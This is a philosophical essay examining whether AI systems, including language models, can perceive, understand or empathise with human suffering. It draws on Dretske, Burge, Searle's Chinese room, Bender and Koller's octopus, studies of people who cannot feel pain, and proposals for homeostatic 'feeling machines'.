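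Nobody assigns functions to a language model's internal states one by one, but *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that training can give a model functions that concern the world. A model's immediate task is to predict the next token. Many developers then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's replies and further training makes highly ranked replies more likely. These people are usually told to favour truthful answers. The paper concludes that such a model has acquired the function of saying true things, so a false reply is a failure by the model's own standard. If it told the user with chest pain that weeks of sharp pain were certainly harmless, it would misrepresent the situation, much as the faulty doorbell does.

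But the problem with the bacteria also arises here. Raters reward replies they believe are true, so one could say that the model's function is to produce replies that raters will accept. Raters can check whether chest pain may be a sign of heart disease, but they can't examine a future user's heart. The argument therefore works better for what a model says about hearts in general than for what it says about a particular user's heart.

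### What stays the same

Burge thinks Dretske's condition is far too easy to meet. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he separates perception from what he calls sensory registration, in which a system reliably responds to something and may benefit from doing so. On Burge's view, the bacterium registers the magnetic field but doesn't perceive anything. *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) explains that Burge refuses to reduce representation to reliable causation, information, or even correlation that serves a function.

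Burge holds that perception requires constancy. A white plate sends much less light to the eye at dusk than at noon, and its outline on the retina changes from a circle to an oval as a person sits down at the table, yet the person still sees a round white plate. The light reaching the eye at any moment could have come from a grey plate in strong light, or from an oval one, so the visual system has to separate the plate's own colour and shape from the effects of lighting and angle. In doing so, it represents a thing in the world rather than only the stimulation at the eye, and it can be wrong about that thing.

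Artiga challenges this sharp division in *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, arguing that many simple detectors are genuine representations because treating them as such helps explain behaviour, guides research and allows for error. A review of Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises two other worries, that Burge relies too heavily on vision and that he separates human perception too neatly from thought. The second worry matters a good deal for suffering, because a nurse who sees that a patient is in pain uses both her eyes and what she knows about the patient's operation.

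The thermostat fails Burge's test because it responds to the temperature of its own strip and can't correct for the sun's heat. An engineer could add a light sensor to make that correction, which would give the thermostat a very small degree of constancy. It is hard to say how many such additions would turn registration into perception.

A good grimace detector recognises a lowered brow in bright or dim light and from the front or the side, so it has some constancy for grimaces. It has constancy for pain only if it can also recognise pain in a face that isn't grimacing. Testing it on thousands of faces in different lighting may measure only its constancy for grimaces.

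A language model receives tokens, and people can express the same loss in different words. "My husband died in March" and "I still cook for two, then remember" can come from the same bereavement, though they have no words in common. If the model treats both as expressions of bereavement, and treats "my phone died in March" differently, it has something like perceptual constancy for loss. This stretches Burge's theory, which he developed for the senses of animals, and he might well not call the model's ability perception.

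### Changing the signs

Together, Dretske and Burge suggest a test that works whichever of them is right. An experimenter keeps a person's condition the same while changing or removing its usual signs, then keeps the signs the same while changing the condition. A system that tracks the condition should respond the same way in the first case and differently in the second. A system that tracks only the signs will do the reverse.

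Suppose Maggie, the elderly mother with a bad knee in Moore's example, stops using the stairs. A grimace detector in the hallway would record an improvement because she no longer winces there, but her daughter Anne, who knows she is avoiding the stairs, would worry more. The same words can also come from people in very different conditions. Someone might type "I can't breathe" while retelling a joke or a few minutes after a wasp sting, and would need an ambulance only in the second case.

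The test is fair only if it leaves the observer some evidence. If a patient under a paralysing drug woke up and the monitors showed no sign of it, nobody could tell from the outside, and missing it would not mean that a human observer lacked perception. An experimenter should therefore remove the familiar signs of suffering but leave less familiar ones, such as a remark about the stairs.

Programmers can also defeat the test by lengthening the list. Once they have heard about Maggie, they can add "no longer uses stairs" to the signs of knee pain, and the detector will pass next time. This is why Dretske's point about open-ended signs is useful. If a system responds correctly to signs that nobody listed and that its training examples didn't contain, the best explanation is that it has some grasp of the condition behind them. Researchers have begun to test language models this way, examining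 both their replies and their internal activity. But when a model has learned from a large part of the internet, it is often hard to know what its training text contained.

Passing would be a matter of degree, as it is for people. Anne can understand Maggie's silences but may misjudge a stranger's, and families sometimes live with a severely depressed person for months without noticing the depression.

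### Whether we see suffering or infer it

Someone might reply that Anne simply sees that her mother is in pain, without working from signs. Philosophers have argued about this for well over a century. Some think we observe only bodies and behaviour and must infer the feelings. In John Stuart Mill's classic version of this view, from 1865, I know from my own case that an injury causes a feeling and that the feeling causes a cry. When I see someone else's injury and hear their cry, I conclude that the feeling came in between. Critics object that this generalises to everyone from a single example. Later defenders of inference often drop the comparison with oneself and argue that pain best explains the other person's behaviour.

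The German philosopher Max Scheler rejected the idea that we infer other people's feelings by analogy with our own. In *The Nature of Sympathy*, he held that we are directly acquainted with a person's joy in their laughter and with their sorrow in their tears. He pointed out that babies respond to expressions long before they could reason by analogy. People also feel their own expressions from the inside and usually don't know what their faces look like when they are sad, so they would have little to compare with the face in front of them. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly denied that we see a twisted face and then infer grief from it, the way a doctor arrives at a diagnosis.

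John McDowell argues that we can sometimes see another person's pain, even though people can fake it. The objection is that a good actor's grimace can look just like a real one, so we seem to see only the grimace and infer the pain. But the possibility of a mistake doesn't rule out seeing the real thing, just as people can see real apples even though they might mistake a wax one for an apple. On McDowell's account, we see only what looks like pain when someone pretends, but we can see the pain itself when someone is in pain and shows it, even though we might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

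Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi have defended the direct view more recently, drawing on developmental psychology and the philosophical study of experience. Gallagher argues that the situation and past dealings with people already inform perception, so we can perceive an emotion without a separate step of inference. Zahavi stresses that seeing another person's grief isn't the same as undergoing it, because otherwise the grief would be one's own. Neither claims that every feeling is visible, and both can allow that people sometimes have to infer what someone feels.

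The two sides may disagree more about wording than about the brain. A scientist could accept that seeing someone's grief feels immediate, and add that it depends on a great deal of unconscious processing in the brain. Something similar is true of the white plate. Whether to call this processing "inference" is partly a choice of terms.

If we infer suffering from behaviour, a machine could in principle do the same. A machine without feelings would have trouble with Mill's version of the inference, which starts from one's own case. But an inference to the best explanation requires only good information about what people do when they are hurt.

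The direct view removes one reason for thinking that machines must fail, because it holds that suffering isn't always hidden behind the face, out of a camera's reach. But a camera can record a face without seeing the grief in it, just as it can record a page of Greek without reading it. Gallagher connects the ability to see emotion with having a body and interacting with other people, and a ward camera lacks both in the sense he means. Wittgenstein called pity "a form of conviction" that someone else is in pain. If he meant that recognising pain partly consists in responding to the person as a fellow creature, then detecting pain accurately would never be enough to recognise it.

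The dispute over direct perception matters less with text. A volunteer on a text-message helpline can't see a face or hear a voice, and has only the same words that a chatbot would receive. This is true even if, as some defenders of direct perception might say, the volunteer perceives the despair in those words.

The objection that a program only detects patterns does not by itself show that a machine can't witness suffering. People also depend on patterns in faces, voices and words, whether they infer another person's suffering from these signs or see it directly, using brains that respond to them. The critic needs to say what people do with these patterns that the machine doesn't, and the usual answer is that people understand what the patterns mean.

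### Searle's room

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) gave the best-known argument that a computer could produce all the right answers without understanding anything. In 1980, he directed it at a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Any reader knows, without being told, that he didn't eat the hamburger. Schank's program could also answer questions about such unstated facts, using a stored "script" of what normally happens in restaurants.

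Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which shapes to hand out in response to other shapes. Unknown to him, the shapes are a story, questions about it and his answers. He becomes so good at following the rules that people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker. He has everything a computer has when it runs the program, yet he doesn't understand the story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle reasons that if running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese. Since he could run it without understanding Chinese, he concludes that running a program is not enough.

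For the same reason, passing the test of changed signs would not have convinced Searle that a system understood. The burned hamburger story is already a small test of this sort, because the reader has to infer something unstated. If someone wrote about chest pains in Chinese, Searle in his room could use his rule book to produce an excellent reply urging them to see a doctor, without knowing that anyone was ill.

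The most common objection is that Searle is only one part of a system. He, the rule book and the paper together might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a brain can understand English though no single cell in it does. Searle answered that he could memorise the whole rule book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the entire system, he argued, and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

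The philosopher David Cole gets around this in a later reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" Cole points out that the answers wouldn't be Searle's or reflect his memories and opinions. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone or something other than Searle, so his own ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about whether it exists. This seems right, but it shows only that Searle's example doesn't rule out a second mind, not that one exists.

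Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it could learn what hamburgers are by handling them. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. He would presumably have said the same of a chatbot with a microphone that picks up sobs. He accepted that a machine could understand, since he regarded the brain as one. But he thought the brain must have physical powers that a program lacks, and compared the program to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which doesn't make anyone wet.

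Searle also discussed the objection that we know other people's minds only through their behaviour, so we should attribute understanding to a computer that behaves equally well. He answered that the issue was what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. That distinction is legitimate, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants evidence that a computer understands. If no behaviour could count as evidence once we know the computer runs a program, then a helpful reply to a person in danger could not count either.

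*Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, a piece in the opinion newsletter Nonzero, claims that large language models fatally undermine Searle's Chinese room argument. Their success alone can't do this, because Searle granted perfect answers from the start. How they are built is more relevant. Schank's team wrote down what happens in restaurants, whereas a language model forms its internal states from examples, and those states might correspond to the world in some orderly way. But a patient enough person could do all of the model's arithmetic by hand, and Searle would say that this person need not understand any of the words.

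Whether Searle's Chinese room understands depends largely on the definition of understanding. If understanding means grasping what a situation means for the person in it, as shown by what one can infer and do, then the room's excellent answers are evidence of understanding somewhere in the system. Searle would reject that definition, and could reasonably say that it describes a useful ability but leaves out what he meant by the word.

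### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar worry to language models in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and begins answering A itself.

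The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, vague praise is an adequate reply because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear attacks A, and she grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself with them. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't invent anything to help. It has learned only the form of language, which Bender and Koller define as the marks or sounds themselves. They define meaning as the link between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

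Searle allowed the machine in his Chinese room perfect answers, whereas Bender and Koller expect their octopus to reveal its lack of understanding when a bear puts someone in danger. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, describes their claim as being that more complicated queries would necessarily expose the octopus's shallow understanding. Their argument thus combines a claim of principle, that form alone can't teach meaning, with a prediction about behaviour.

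### How words might reach the world

One reply is that a word's meaning lies largely in its connections with other words, which philosophers call its inferential role. Someone who knows the word "widow" knows that a widow's spouse has died and that the first Christmas afterwards may be hard. An octopus that learned enough such connections would know a good deal about widows. The reply works best for words such as "and" or "therefore", whose meaning consists almost entirely of such connections. For a word such as "bear", which stands for something in the world, it faces a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. A person who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary would go from one string of characters to another without finding out what any of them stood for.

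Researchers have therefore looked for signs that a model can learn how the world is arranged from text alone, an idea covered by the term "world model". *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) quotes a definition of the term by Yildirim and Paul, which requires representations to preserve the structure of real things and to affect behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière review several experiments. In one from 2022, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 how some colour names match numerical colour codes, and it then gave good codes for colours they had not included. Other researchers predicted city coordinates from language models' internal states with better than chance accuracy. Another study found simple mathematical mappings between the internal states of twelve models trained only on text and fourteen trained only on pictures.

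*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies this last kind of result to the octopus. If researchers can match a text-only model's representation of a word to an image model's representation of the thing it names, the octopus may have learned more about coconuts from the cable than Bender and Koller supposed.

Similarity of structure isn't enough for meaning, though. As Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge, almost any collection of things can be matched to almost any other if one is free to choose the matching. A plan of the London Underground might happen to have the same shape as the wiring in a radio without being about radios. They think that something must also connect the model's states to the right things, and they find part of that connection in testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it because they learned the word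 from others whose use of it traces back to the metal. A language model could be another link in such a chain. A person who has never had heart disease can talk about it, and perhaps a chatbot can too. Margalit denied that such second-hand knowledge makes a moral witness, but it may be enough for knowing what one is talking about.

The reviewed experiments deal mostly with colours and places, whose order is easy to check. The same may not hold for grief. People write plenty about it, but they also conceal it, describe it in borrowed phrases, and often write about it long afterwards.

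Another reply is to let the octopus see. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large AI models, reads Bender and Koller as allowing that other kinds of data could make a difference, especially if the octopus could also cooperate with the islanders on shared tasks. The report accepts that the octopus lacks crucial information but argues that this doesn't show models in general can't understand.

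Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that giving a model more senses would settle the philosophical question. They imagine scientists fitting millions of people with implants at birth that record everything they see, hear and do over a lifetime. A model trained to continue these recordings would have access to every recorded cry and grimace. But it would still be predicting the next stretch of a recording, as a language model predicts the next word, and would never have met any of the people. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained on images and text can even be worse off than a text-only one if nothing in its training gives it the function of representing the world accurately. Adding cameras and microphones to a hospital chatbot could therefore make it far better informed about patients without answering the philosophical question.

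### What current models do about the bear

A chatbot sent A's message today will usually give sensible advice about backing away and not relying on the sticks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise didn't accept the chest-pain user's own reassurance. If Bender and Koller were predicting that systems of this general kind would be helpless in an emergency, their prediction now looks wrong.

It is less clear that the octopus argument applies to these systems. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) pointed out that the argument doesn't support strong predictions about models that learn from images as well as text, or that get further training of another kind. Leading chatbots have usually had both. They have also been trained on far more than two islanders' messages, including a great deal of advice about bears. A chatbot's advice about a bear may therefore repeat what rangers have written, but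 most people who know what to do also learned it from a ranger or a leaflet.

A better test would use a message that doesn't mention the bear. Suppose a camper writes, "Something big got into the bins last night and our tent won't zip. Is it all right to leave the bacon out to cool?" The camper asks only about food, not for help. A reply that covered only how long cooked bacon keeps would be accurate but could get the camper hurt. Telling the camper to lock the bacon in the car would show an understanding of the danger, at least if understanding is a matter of what one can infer and do.

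Even many such replies would not settle the whole dispute. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) objects that the octopus test shares severe drawbacks with Turing's original test, which a machine passes if people take it for human. Whether A becomes suspicious depends partly on A. The 2021 report on large models adds that behavioural tests always have gaps that might let an unsophisticated system pass. Bender and Koller's claim of principle follows from how they define meaning, so good advice to campers could not refute it. Nor would such advice satisfy someone who thinks that only a being that can be hurt knows what danger is, since that is a claim about feeling and needs separate arguments.

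## Whether a witness must be able to suffer

People who get migraines sometimes say that nobody who hasn't had one can understand. Applied to machines, the thought is that only a being that can suffer can take in another's suffering. This could mean that a being that can't suffer can't know when others are suffering, or how badly; that it may know this perfectly well but can't care; or that, however much it knows and however kindly it acts, it can't keep a sufferer company as a fellow creature can. These claims need separate arguments. A doctor who has never been depressed may know a great deal about depression, and a dog can keep a dying man company without knowing that he is dying. None of the three claims requires the witness to be in danger at the time, as Margalit's moral witness must be.

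### People who cannot feel pain

Researchers can test the claim about knowing, because a few people have never felt physical pain. Children with this condition, congenital insensitivity to pain, may bite their tongues badly or walk on a broken foot without noticing. *Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer, 2006) compared twelve people with the condition to people who feel pain normally.

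The participants rated how much imaginary situations described in words would hurt, and judged how much pain people were in from their facial expressions. The patients answered much as the others did on both tasks. Everyone then watched video clips of events that would cause pain, in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted. The patients gave these clips lower and more variable ratings than the others did, and were less upset by them.

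The patients therefore knew what hurts and could read pain in a face, but tended to underestimate it when they had only the event to judge by. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, both for the faces and for the accidents, whereas the researchers found no such link in the comparison group. In a brain-imaging study published in 2009, Danziger and other colleagues showed that two regions often thought to be involved in sharing others' pain, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, responded normally in such patients. Activity in these regions can't simply reproduce the observer's own past pain, since these patients had never felt any.

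This is good evidence against the migraine sufferer's claim, at least for physical pain, though twelve people is a small group. It is weaker evidence about machines, because the patients had been frightened, lonely and embarrassed, and may have worked out what pain is like from those and other bad experiences. The link with emotional empathy suggests that some of them did. So the study shows that a person can recognise a kind of suffering they have never had, but it can't show that a being with no bad experiences could do the same.

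A lifetime without pain made no detectable difference on the task that used verbal descriptions, which is the one most like a language model's work. The accident clips are harder to reconcile with the view that a machine can be a witness, because the patients did worst when nobody showed distress. But the patients misjudged how much an event hurts, and a system could learn to correct that mistake from the ratings of people who feel pain.

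In a 1982 thought experiment, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she leaves it and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Some philosophers think she learns a new fact, and others that she only gains an ability, such as being able to imagine red. A machine could similarly know every physical fact about pain without knowing what pain feels like. That would matter if someone wanted it to describe what a heart attack is like, but much less to the user with chest pain, who needs someone to realise that the pain may be dangerous.

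### An argument of principle

The best-known argument that a machine can't empathise is mostly about caring. Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argue in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021) that empathic AI in medicine is impossible, unethical or both, and that better engineering would not help. They accept that AI may become good at cognitive empathy, but their argument is about the empathy that doctors and nurses show at the bedside.

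They define this clinical empathy as imagining, guided by one's own emotions, what a particular moment is like for a particular patient. A doctor can't resonate with a patient at will, but if she chooses to pay attention, resonance often follows. It helps her imagine the patient's situation better, which engages her more. Because she is imagining this patient's predicament and not what she would feel in it, she attends to what matters in the case.

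The paper gives three medical reasons for wanting this. Patients often hold back at first and only hint at their worries, for example by saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and they disclose more once they sense that the doctor has noticed. Patients fail to follow about half of medical recommendations, and are more likely to follow them if they trust the doctor, which depends partly on whether the doctor seems worried about worrying things. People who felt their doctor empathised when giving them a cancer diagnosis coped better afterwards.

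According to this argument, a machine can only represent a hypothetical patient and apply that representation to the real one by some rule. It has no motive to help anyone, so if it picks out what matters to a patient, it does so by accident. The paper calls an imitation that produces the same behaviour "empathy*" and concludes that it is not even a form of attention.

Montemayor and colleagues write that the giver of empathy "needs no qualitative states", meaning states that feel a certain way from the inside, so they do not object that the machine feels nothing. They require only that the interaction involve emotional beings, which they say is compatible with theories that treat emotions as judgements. In a footnote, they extend their objection to future machines that might be conscious, because these too would lack the social and emotional motivation that directs attention to another person.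 This seems to conflict with an earlier part of the paper, where they root empathy in visceral, biological emotion and say that people who empathise are "having an experience". On a consistent reading, their argument requires the listener to care but leaves open whether caring has to feel like anything.

The claim about accidents is the weak step. A chatbot asks how long the chest pain has lasted because its training made such questions likely in such conversations, and it would probably ask again tomorrow. That is no more a matter of luck than a thermostat turning on the heating. The real objection may be that the machine does not ask for the patient's sake. This could well be true, but it concerns motives and does not show that the question was unreliable. The picture of a rule applied to a hypothetical patient also fits a triage form better than a language model, which processes the patient's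 own words.

Another difficulty with the medical evidence is that all three benefits depend on what the patient perceives, so a convincing imitation of empathy might produce them too. The authors reply that if a person with dementia benefits because she believes the empathy is real, the hospital has deceived her. They doubt that patients who know they are talking to software would benefit, though they say that someone should test this. They would accept a program that worked like a "smart journal" and helped people reflect on their moods, but they object to calling it empathy. Hospitals are short of money, and if the word came to cover software, patients might stop expecting sympathy from the staff. That worry would remain even if the argument of principle failed.

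### Caring without sharing

Montemayor and colleagues also warn that a machine with cognitive empathy alone would resemble a psychopath, who reads people well and feels no remorse. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, make the same comparison more cautiously. They cite a 2005 review by the psychologist James Blair, who found that people with psychopathic traits respond less to others' distress but can still represent what others think and feel. People can therefore understand what others feel without feeling much in response. But Fabes and colleagues add that this doesn't show what a language model is doing, because a psychopath has blunted emotional capacities and, in their view, the model has none. A psychopath also has his own goals, which may include money or revenge, and uses what he knows about people to pursue them. A chatbot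 that feels no remorse may also feel no greed, although the company that runs it still needs to make money.

The psychologist Paul Bloom doubts that people need to share others' feelings in order to treat them well. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares affective empathy to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He cites an experiment in which Daniel Batson and colleagues told participants about Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. Participants could move her up the list, ahead of children whose need was greater or who had waited longer. About three-quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of those asked to stay objective. Bloom also points to research in which low empathy predicted aggression only weakly, which makes the comparison with psychopaths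 less alarming.

Bloom recommends what he calls rational compassion, in which people care about others and use reason to decide how to help. If he is right, a machine doesn't need affective empathy to care about people, so it doesn't have to share their pain. It would still need empathic concern, because the compassion Bloom describes is a kind of concern for others, usually a warm one.

*In praise of empathic AI*, a 2024 article by Inzlicht, Cameron, Bloom and colleagues, asks whether AI's expressions of empathy help people, and sets aside whether AI can be empathic. People tend to avoid empathising with strangers, get tired of empathising, favour their own group, and bend rules for those they feel for, as many of Batson's participants did. Inzlicht and colleagues ran informal trials, with prompts modelled on classic experiments, in which ChatGPT showed none of these tendencies.

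Inzlicht and colleagues also see dangers in a listener that is always sympathetic. It might support someone who wanted to exploit the people close to them, and it might make ordinary friends, whose sympathy has limits, seem cold. They think hiding the source of the sympathy would be manipulative. Their case may be enough for a health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot to people who would otherwise get nothing, but they don't try to answer Montemayor and colleagues on whether the machine cares.

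A third reply is that medicine never required shared feeling. Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, trace the word "empathy" to the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling-into", which a philosopher coined in 1873 for the way people project themselves into works of art. The word came to be about other people only in the late 1940s. Since the 1950s and 1960s, writers on healthcare have increasingly used it to mean understanding what a patient feels without sharing the feeling, and communicating that understanding. A machine could plausibly meet that definition.

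An AI system might not meet the whole medical definition, however. Howcroft and colleagues also list the components of clinical empathy identified by an analysis of existing definitions, and these include some emotional response, "such as concern". So the medical definition, like Bloom's argument, doesn't require the listener to share the patient's feelings but may still require concern. The definition was controversial before anyone applied it to chatbots. Halpern, one of Montemayor's co-authors, criticised the ideal of the detached doctor in *From Detached Concern to Empathy* in 2001.

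*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) suggests that no single definition of empathic AI fits every use, because different uses require different abilities. A care assistant may only need to help, but many writers think patients in psychotherapy or long-term treatment for chronic illness have to feel that someone cares about them for their own sake.

### What empathy costs

In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, the psychologist Anat Perry (2023) offers another reason to think that machines can't provide this. She observes that people like AI-written sympathy until they learn where it came from. Her explanation is partly that nobody has shared their pain or joy. She also argues, as she later did with Rubin and colleagues, that people have to ration their empathy, so receiving it shows that one matters to the giver, while a chatbot's sympathy takes no effort and so doesn't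 show this.

This is a good account of what sympathy communicates. If a friend with two jobs and a baby drives across town to sit with someone in hospital, the patient learns something they would not learn from an office card. But the drive is evidence that the friend cares, not the caring itself. A grandmother who comforts a child effortlessly does not love the child less than one who finds it exhausting. Perry's argument shows that a machine can't prove its concern in the usual way, but not that it has none.

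Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, criticize the argument on similar grounds. They say a parent's empathy is valuable even if the child doesn't believe in it. They also cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. The people hugged would hardly value the hugs less if they found out that the hugger believed empathy is unlimited.

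Tagesson and Stenseke's own suggestion for a better machine is less convincing. They imagine a personal algorithm tuned to one human being, who would matter more to it than anyone else. It would be selective, as human empathy is, but would give nothing up for the person. If it favours Maggie because her daughter pays the subscription, Maggie can infer that her daughter cares about her, but not that the algorithm does. Tagesson and Stenseke allow that there may be obstacles in principle to full artificial empathy, but argue that recipients' attitudes are not one of them.

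Running a chatbot uses electricity and expensive chips, but the company pays for these, and the model gives up nothing to reply. The argument about sacrifice therefore depends on whether the machine has anything to lose. In Nautilus' *Your Chatbot Friend Is Only Pretending to Like You*, Perry says that chatbots can express an understanding of someone's perspective and a wish to relieve their pain, but can't share the pain, because that ability comes from real-life experience.

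### Shared vulnerability

Some philosophers think machines lack a share in the human condition. In her 2026 article *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka applies this to grave decisions, such as a life sentence or the refusal of a life-saving treatment. She argues that even if the AI gets the answer right, something has gone wrong if no one has "borne the moral weight" of the decision, that is, endorsed it for this particular person while aware of what it will do to their life.

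Susienka bases this on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply as human moral agents. A defendant sent to prison by a correct calculation has had an accurate result, but nobody has looked at him as an equal and taken responsibility for what happens to him. Susienka describes the judge's role as bearing witness, and thinks a life-changing decision about another person should move the judge. She also doubts that having a judge sign off the machine's answer would help much, since people tend to defer to such systems and the judge might end up merely taking the blame.

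In her view, an AI can't bear this weight because it lacks self-consciousness, emotions and a body like ours, and it doesn't share the vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. She says little about why vulnerability is needed, but a possible reason is that it helps a judge understand how much a sentence takes away. Most judges have never been to prison, but they know that they will live only once and could lose their freedom, their families or their health, so they have some sense of how much twenty years is. A system that can't lose anything might lack that sense, even if it has the number.

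If that is right, it supports only the very general requirement that a judge be able to lose things, which fits Fineman's view that vulnerability is universal. The judge need not have lost what the defendant is about to lose. Vulnerability alone would not be enough. Susienka adds that even an AI capable of bearing the weight would lack the obligations that a doctor has to a patient or citizens have to one another. She is also writing about people who decide someone's fate, whereas the user with chest pain has asked for an opinion. A listener could respect this user without deciding anything for them.

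Wagner (2026) argues in *Why care resists coding* that a medical AI can't stand in relations of dependency and vulnerability, because it is not "a being whose needs can call for care". He draws on care ethics, which treats dependence as a normal part of life. A nurse who looks after patients will one day be a patient too, and both the nurse and the patients know this. The psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs, whom Wagner cites, calls the space that people share in this way "conviviality" and thinks AI can't enter it.

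Wagner's evidence about touch complicates this. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospital staff put latex gloves filled with warm water into the hands of patients isolated in intensive care. The patients' blood pressure fell and their blood oxygen rose, but researchers did not compare the glove with a real hand. In another experiment, a small robot called Nao touched people on the shoulder while they watched a stressful film. Their heart rates were lower than those of people it didn't touch, but they reported no less distress, and up to 36 per cent disliked the touch or would have preferred none. People can apparently take some physical comfort from an object with nothing at stake, even though a glove cannot keep them company.

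Wagner often limits his claims to systems as engineers currently design them, and his argument ultimately relies more on answerability than on vulnerability. He doesn't object to AI that helps a nurse who remains responsible. Shared vulnerability best explains the value of company. When Anne sits with Maggie, neither of them can repair the knee, but Anne will grow old too, and Maggie once sat with her own parents. A chatbot may understand far more about arthritis than Anne does without sharing Maggie's vulnerability.

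Keeping someone company also changes the person who does it, as Moore says of Anne. Fabes and colleagues argue that in a conversation with an AI companion, only the user changes in this way. Talking to the companion alters the user's brain, but the companion's trained weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a reply, stay the same. On the companion's side, only a stored record changes, and someone can edit or delete it. If Maggie talked to the companion every night for a year, it would have a long file about her knee but would otherwise be the same as on the first night. Companies can train a small set of extra weights for each user, though they rarely do. The change would then go deeper, but it still wouldn't mean that Maggie's troubles had affected the companion the way they affect Anne.

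### Machines with something at stake

One response to the objection that nothing matters to machines is to build machines to which things do matter. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed this in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within the range it needs to survive. Damasio regards feelings as the mind's expression of how well this process is going. Man and Damasio suggest giving robots soft, sensor-filled bodies that could be damaged in many small ways, and making the robots responsible for keeping themselves intact. Such a robot might have something equivalent to feelings, and its own reasons for what it does.

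In the same year, the Japanese roboticist Minoru Asada also proposed that a robot with an artificial sense of pain could learn to connect its own pain with the signs of pain in others. He hoped that empathy and eventually morality would develop from this. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argued in *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023) that artificial empathy without feeling encourages sociopathic behaviour, and called for AI that is "artificially vulnerable". They share Montemayor's fear of the psychopathic machine but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, since they want engineers to supply the missing feeling.

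Engineers have built only parts of this. Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin gave a robot arm a reflex that pulls it away from harmful contact, and reacts more strongly to more dangerous contact. Asada's colleagues at Osaka University have made Affetto, a robot child's head whose face can wince, and soft sensors that can tell a stroke from a blow. Most of the work on homeostasis takes place in computer simulations, where the mathematics is simple. The programmer chooses a target for some internal variable, such as an energy level of 100, and defines the agent's "drive" as the variable's distance from that target. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive. An agent that goes from 40 to 70 cuts its drive from 60 to 30 and gets a reward of 30. One that goes from 90 to 120 overshoots, so its drive rises from 10 to 20 and its reward is -10.

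Naoto Yoshida and Man used agents of this kind in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024). In one version, an agent could observe its partner's internal state, which the researchers treated as cognitive empathy. In another, the partner's state also directly affected the agent's own, which they treated as affective empathy. Across three simple environments, agents learned to help only when their partner's state directly affected their own.

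The simulation's design nearly guarantees this result, so it is weak support for the view that caring requires shared distress. An agent that could only observe its partner gained nothing by helping, so it had no reason to learn to help. If the programmers had rewarded it directly for its partner's recovery, it would presumably have learned to help without any coupling. The simulation shows that coupling can produce helpful behaviour, but not that coupling is necessary.

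Regulating a variable probably doesn't make a system vulnerable, either. A thermostat regulates a variable, and a laptop dims its screen when the battery runs low. The agent with an energy level of 40 is in no danger, because the number doesn't represent anything the agent needs, and if the agent "dies" the program starts another round. A robot with a real battery is a little closer to being vulnerable, but when the battery runs flat someone can recharge it with nothing lost. An animal that stops regulating itself dies, and nobody can restart it. The soft robots that Man and Damasio describe might come closer to being vulnerable than the battery-powered robot if their damage were permanent and they had to keep repairing the parts that do the repairing.

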